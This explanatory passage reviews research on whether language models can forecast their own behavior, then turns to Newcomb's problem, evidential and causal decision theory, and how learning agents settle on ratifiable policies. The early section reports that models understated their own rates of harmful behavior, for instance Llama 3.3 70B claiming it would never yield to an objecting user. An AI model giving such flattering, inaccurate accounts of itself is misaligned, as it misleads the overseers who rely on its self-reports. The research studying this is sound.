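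Each model predicted its own rate for each situation, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
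| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general did. These self-reports correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

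This was not simply because all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of measurable variation specific to one model ranged from about 4% in a test of knowledge to about 97% in some tests with tools, so those tool tests left much to predict that was particular to each model.

Correlation measures only whether a model ranks situations correctly, so forecasts that correlate well can still be badly calibrated. Given only a description, the models also understated their rates by 19 percentage points on average. In the tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user, for any subject.

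*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found more self-knowledge in models. The models had to make narrower predictions, such as the third word of the answer they were about to give, without writing out any reasoning first. They predicted the third word correctly between 38% and 60% of the time. Across four kinds of task, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p = 0.021$).

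One of the four tasks resembles forecasting a decision before deliberating. Naphade and colleagues gave each model a moral dilemma ten times, let it reason, and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemma were.

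The two studies can both be right. The next few words, or the answer to one dilemma, may already be partly settled inside the model when it makes the prediction. To know its rate of a behavior across many situations, a model would need something like a record of its behavior, because no single response shows that rate. Naphade and colleagues also didn't ask about AI agents in general, the comparison that accounted for most of the apparent self-knowledge in the other study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that the evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

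In most of these tests, the models made their predictions separately from the behavior they were predicting, so the forecasts didn't influence it. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, the training changed that behavior. The models became better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on, but their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Measuring the new behavior and training again might make the forecasts match the behavior, but as with the newspaper that retrains on its own effect on bank runs, the result could depend on the starting point.

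## Forecasting what a predictor has done

In Newcomb's problem, an agent has to forecast what a predictor did after he forecast her choice. She sees an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what she should do.

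Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Clara and David each play every day. Clara always takes only the opaque box, and David always takes both boxes. Before choosing, each forecasts the probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Clara takes one box | David takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the opaque box is full | 99% | 1% |
| Days on which it is full | 99% | 1% |
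| Expected Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Average winnings (dollars) | 990,000 | 11,000 |

David's average comes from getting 1,000 dollars every day and a million on one day in a hundred. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have equal Brier scores. A newcomer therefore can't use calibration to decide whose policy to copy, because each forecast is correct for the policy that goes with it.

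Philosophers usually assume that each person plays only once, so nobody has a reason to build a reputation. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists this among the conditions of the problem. Under this assumption, the same figures describe two large groups of people who each play once.

### Two readings of the same records

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree here, as they do about Death in Damascus. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the evidential theory requires an agent to list possible states of the world that her action gives no evidence about, while the causal theory requires states that her action can't affect.

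An evidential decision theorist compares the two records. If a newcomer takes only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, so she can expect $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the opaque one is only 1% likely to be full, so she can expect $11,000. She has no reason to think that the predictor understands her less well than he understood Clara and David, so she should do what Clara does. Neal calculates that taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

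A causal decision theorist compares each record with what was in the boxes. The newcomer can't change the contents, so she should use the same probability $q$ that the opaque box is full for both options:

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000.$$

Taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more for every $q$. Clara would have averaged 991,000 dollars on her days if she had taken both, and David would have averaged only 10,000 on his if he had taken one. David took all the money in front of him and is poorer because the predictor put less there. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, but still calls that choice irrational.

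In repeated-game terms, Clara's swap regret is 1,000 dollars a day and David's is zero. But calculating swap regret means changing the actions while keeping the recorded outcomes fixed, and the two theories differ on whether to do that here.

Clara's wealth doesn't settle the matter. *Functional Decision Theory* attributes to James Joyce the causal theorist's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, add that any decision theory does worse than a rival in a problem that pays people for using the rival. An evidential theorist can answer that this predictor pays people according to what they choose, however they arrive at the choice. A causal theorist will reply that he pays people according to his prediction, which nobody can influence by the time Clara chooses. Under both theories, she should commit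 to one box if she can bind herself before he makes the prediction.

Neal thinks that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor could be moderately accurate by sorting people into categories, such as age or education, and Neal argues that people should then take both boxes. But he thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating each person's thoughts. If the simulated person is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, she can't tell whether she is the real one. There is then a 50% chance that her choice determines what goes into the box, and a 50% chance that it only determines whether the real person gets the extra 1,000 dollars. The causal advantage of taking one box is

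$$\tfrac12 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500 \text{ dollars.}$$

So a causal decision theorist can take one box without giving up her theory. Her reason is that her choice may now affect the contents, which the usual version of Newcomb's problem rules out. The argument also depends on a disputed view of consciousness.

### Forecasts that no record tests

Clara also needs a forecast of what she would find if she took both boxes. An evidential theorist would say the opaque box is then 1% likely to be full. A causal theorist would say that on a day like hers, it would still be 99% likely to be full if she took both. Clara has never taken both, so her record fits either answer, even after a million days. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) reports finding no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities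 these problems require.

Clara can experiment by taking both boxes on 100 randomly chosen days out of the next 10,000. What she learns depends on whether the predictor foresees the experiments or only knows her habit.

| The predictor foresees | Full on ordinary days | Full on experimental days | Average from one box | Average from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's choice | 99% | 1% | 990,000 | 11,000 |
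| Only her habit | 99% | 99% | 990,000 | 991,000 |

If the predictor foresees Clara's experiments, taking both boxes looks much worse than taking one. If he knows only her habit, taking both looks 1,000 dollars better, and she may decide to do it every day. The predictor will soon notice the new habit and leave the opaque box empty on 99% of days, so her average will fall to 11,000 dollars. If she then experiments with taking one box, she will average 10,000 dollars on those days, which seems to confirm that taking both is better. Her experiments correctly measure the effect of departing from her habit once, but not the effect of the habit itself.

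A little foresight is enough to reverse the result. If the predictor foresees a fraction $\varphi$ of the experiments and otherwise expects her usual choice, taking both boxes earns an average of

$$991{,}000 - 980{,}000\,\varphi$$

dollars. This falls below 990,000 once he foresees more than about one experiment in 980.

Clara needs only a few experiments to tell the two predictors in the table apart, because the opaque box will be almost always empty or almost always full. She would need about 40,000 experiments to detect the 1,000-dollar advantage with reasonable confidence from her average winnings alone, because the occasional empty box makes the average vary so much.

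She can learn from the experiments what the predictor foresees, but not which decision theory to follow. A causal theorist can say that an experiment is properly random only if nothing else depends on which days she picks, and that this condition fails when the predictor foresees her picks and fills the box accordingly. An evidential theorist can reply that the predictor foresees her ordinary choices just as well, so experiments that he foresees are the relevant ones.

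When the predictor knows only a person's habit, causal and evidential decision theory agree about a single choice. Neal describes people who choose at random, half of them taking one box with 80% probability and the other half with 20%. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee anyone's final choice, so he is right 80% of the time. A person who knows she belongs to the first group can work out that the opaque box is full. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

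Other knowledge can have the same effect. Neal discusses a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues about a game show whose oracle is right 99% of the time. One contestant says the oracle asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Nearly all her fellow students favor taking both boxes, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. The 99% figure is correct for contestants in general, but wrong as a forecast of what she would find if she took one box.

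*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a realistic example of an experiment that measures the wrong thing. A company tests a self-driving car by choosing at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. Once the company has sold many careful cars, drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off. Journeys then take longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

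### Agents that learn from their payoffs

Bell and colleagues studied a learning program that keeps experimenting in an environment where payoffs can depend on the program's *policy* as well as on the action it takes. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the program chooses its actions. The program estimates the value of each action from the payoffs it has received and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate.

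In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor knows the program's policy but not the action that it will draw. If the program takes one box with probability $p$, the opaque box is full with probability $p$. One box is then worth $10p$ on average and both are worth $10p + 5$, so the program's average payoff is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

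| Probability of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

In every row, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. A program that learns these values correctly will take both boxes more and more often, and its average payoff will fall towards 5. Always taking one box is the best policy and pays 10, but the program moves away from it for the same reason as Clara.

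Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a program settles on must be *ratifiable*, provided that the program's estimates become accurate for that policy and it eventually chooses almost only the actions with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest value available, given that the program follows that policy. If one of these actions were worse than another, its accurate estimate would be lower, and the program would stop choosing it. In Newcomb's problem with this predictor, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

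If the program stops experimenting, the theorem guarantees only that the actions it continues to use have equal values. An action it has stopped trying could be better. Because a program that always takes one box gets no data on what taking both would pay that day, it can continue to take one box forever, and it earns more than it would by experimenting.

A ratifiable policy exists if the payoffs change continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with a fixed-point theorem, much as Grunberg and Modigliani did for public forecasts. But the program may never reach such a policy. In Death in Damascus, for example, only an even mixture is ratifiable, and a program that picks the action with the highest estimate, except in occasional experiments, never mixes evenly.

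Choosing more gradually doesn't always help. A *softmax* program gives every action some probability, with more for actions that look better, and becomes more decisive over time. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one third. Near this policy, the payoffs push the program away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that, under conditions that softmax programs can meet, with probability one the policy does not converge.

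Bell and colleagues also tested softmax programs on a version of Death in Damascus with a smaller penalty in Aleppo. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and this policy is also ratifiable. The programs reliably found it if the randomness in their choices decreased slowly enough. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations for each rate of decrease they tried.

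The programs did much worse at rock-paper-scissors when the opponent chose each move with the same probability as the program, a win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. In the five runs shown for each type of program, neither type settled on a policy. A program that experimented 1% of the time kept switching between moves and stayed with each one for longer and longer, so even its long-run frequencies didn't seem to converge. This resembles the lengthening cycles of fictitious play in Shapley's game. Bell and colleagues think convergence is impossible here but have not proved it.

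Their theorems are mostly about simple programs and, for the action frequencies, about problems with a single repeated decision. The ratifiability theorem also covers programs that estimate values with a neural network, but only if those estimates become accurate.

### What other learners do

In other research, learning programs take one box. This is compatible with the theorem because the predictor may foresee the action itself. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor does this with fixed accuracy and the program can't randomize unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the program learns that taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000, so it takes one.

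*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that standard learning algorithms facing a version of Newcomb's problem learned the choice with the highest expected utility. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) showed more generally that an agent who repeats what has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* describes agents with limited computing power who learn to estimate the rewards their choices will bring. They also learn to take one box, although the theory guarantees reasonable behavior only in the limit. The paper rejects the idea that a rational agent must minimize regret, because doing so can mean minimizing the rewards the agent actually gets. David, for example, has no regret but makes 979,000 dollars a day less than Clara.

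A program can also take one box when the predictor sees only its policy, if it evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program of this kind. It chooses the policy with the best guaranteed payoff over all the environments that it considers possible. In their test, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability

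$$p\,(2\alpha - 1) + (1-\alpha).$$

Each percentage point added to $p$ raises the chance of a full box by $2\alpha - 1$ points and lowers the chance of collecting the extra dollar by one point. Taking one box is therefore best if $10(2\alpha-1) > 1$, or $\alpha > 0.55$. The program correctly switched at this accuracy.

However, Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It avoids Clara's mistake because those inputs specify how the box depends on her habit, which her experiments couldn't show her. Bell and colleagues suggest that a program could learn to predict its payoff from its policy, but say it is unclear how practical this would be. The program would at least have to keep each policy long enough for the predictor to react to it.

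### An offer that exposes the forecast

In Newcomb's problem, David's forecast of 1% stays correct when he acts on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer found a problem in which a causal decision theorist acts on a forecast that his own action makes wrong.

A seller offers two boxes for a dollar each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. We assume for now that the buyer has no way to randomize that the seller can't foresee.

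Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and $p_0$ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she expected him to buy it, so its chance of being full is $p_0 + p_2$, and that of box 2 is $p_0 + p_1$. Together these come to

$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1,$$

so at least one box must be at least 50% likely to be full. A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. He values this box at 1.50 dollars or more, expects to gain at least 50 cents, and buys it.

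The seller correctly predicts the buyer's choice 75% of the time, so the box he buys is full only 25% of the time. It contains 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents per purchase. Over 100 days he pays 100 dollars and gets back about 75, although his forecasts implied that he would get back at least 150. An evidential buyer buys neither box, because whichever one he chose would probably be empty.

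The buyer forecasts at least 50% for every box he buys, but the frequency is 25%, so his calibration error on those boxes is at least 0.25. Pooling nearby forecasts can't cancel this error, because the forecasts are all too high.

The buyer's record can still look perfect if it includes the boxes he didn't buy. Suppose he gives each box a 50% chance of being full every day, and the seller always expects him to buy one of them. After 100 days, about 25 of the 100 boxes he bought and 75 of the 100 he didn't buy were full, which is half of all 200 boxes. An inspector has to check the bought boxes separately to find the error.

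As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, because his own purchase is evidence of it. If he then announced 25%, he would be calibrated. His mistake is to base his decision on a forecast that he will abandon as soon as he has acted on it.

### Changing one's mind and tossing a coin

The buyer could revise his forecast earlier, when he first leans towards a box. Suppose he is sure to buy one and gives box 1 a probability of $x$. If the seller's errors always consist in expecting the other box, the chances that the boxes are full are

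$$\text{box 1: } 0.75 - 0.5x, \qquad \text{box 2: } 0.25 + 0.5x.$$

As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards one option makes the other look better. The buyer is indifferent only at $x = 50\%$, where each box still seems worth 1.50 dollars. He therefore still wants to buy and needs some way to choose between the boxes. If he breaks ties by taking box 1, the seller can foresee that. Revising his beliefs helps him only if she can foresee his indifference but not how he will resolve it.

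Deciding not to buy isn't stable for a causal buyer either, so none of his three options is ratifiable. If he were sure he would buy nothing, he would expect the seller to have foreseen this and filled both boxes, and he would then want to buy one.

A fair coin can solve the problem, depending on what the seller knows about it.

| What the seller knows | Average result if he tosses a coin and buys |
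|---|---|
| That he will toss, but not how the coin will land | gains 50 cents |
| How the coin will land, with 75% accuracy | loses 25 cents |
| That he will toss, and she leaves both boxes empty if so | loses 1 dollar |
| She sees him toss and then empties both boxes | loses 1 dollar |

If she can't foresee how the coin will land, the box he buys is full half the time, and his forecast of 50% is correct. But, as in Damascus, ordinary causal decision theory gives him no positive reason to toss the coin.

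If the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, a buyer who expects to toss should buy nothing, but that choice again isn't stable. If she instead watches him and empties the boxes only when he tosses, tossing causes the loss, so a causal buyer will pick a box without the coin and lose 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that detecting a toss is at least as realistic as predicting a choice.

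The seller would need to predict the causal decision theorist only slightly better than chance. If she were right 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the box she expected him to leave. He would value one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, but the box he bought would contain about $0.99 on average. People are usually at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who knows the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

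### Paying to avoid the offer

The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday the buyer can pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. On Monday he forecasts Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would. He expects to buy a box that is 25% likely to be full and to lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

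Between Monday and Tuesday the buyer learns nothing about the boxes, and the seller does nothing to them. The buyer uses the calibrated forecast of 25% on Monday only because he isn't yet the one choosing. Unlike a person who would commit to one box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks at her but would take both afterwards, he can't point to a moment when he lost his influence over the contents.

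He would avoid the fee by following the plan he would have chosen in advance, since buying nothing on either day is better than paying it. But this modification doesn't help when he faces the offer only once.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to the orthodox causal theory. They also describe a modified version of the theory that the offer doesn't refute. In that version, the buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy neither box. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both, because that pays 1,000 dollars more under every distribution. The offer is a strong argument against acting on a forecast that the action will make wrong, but it doesn't show that David should take one box.
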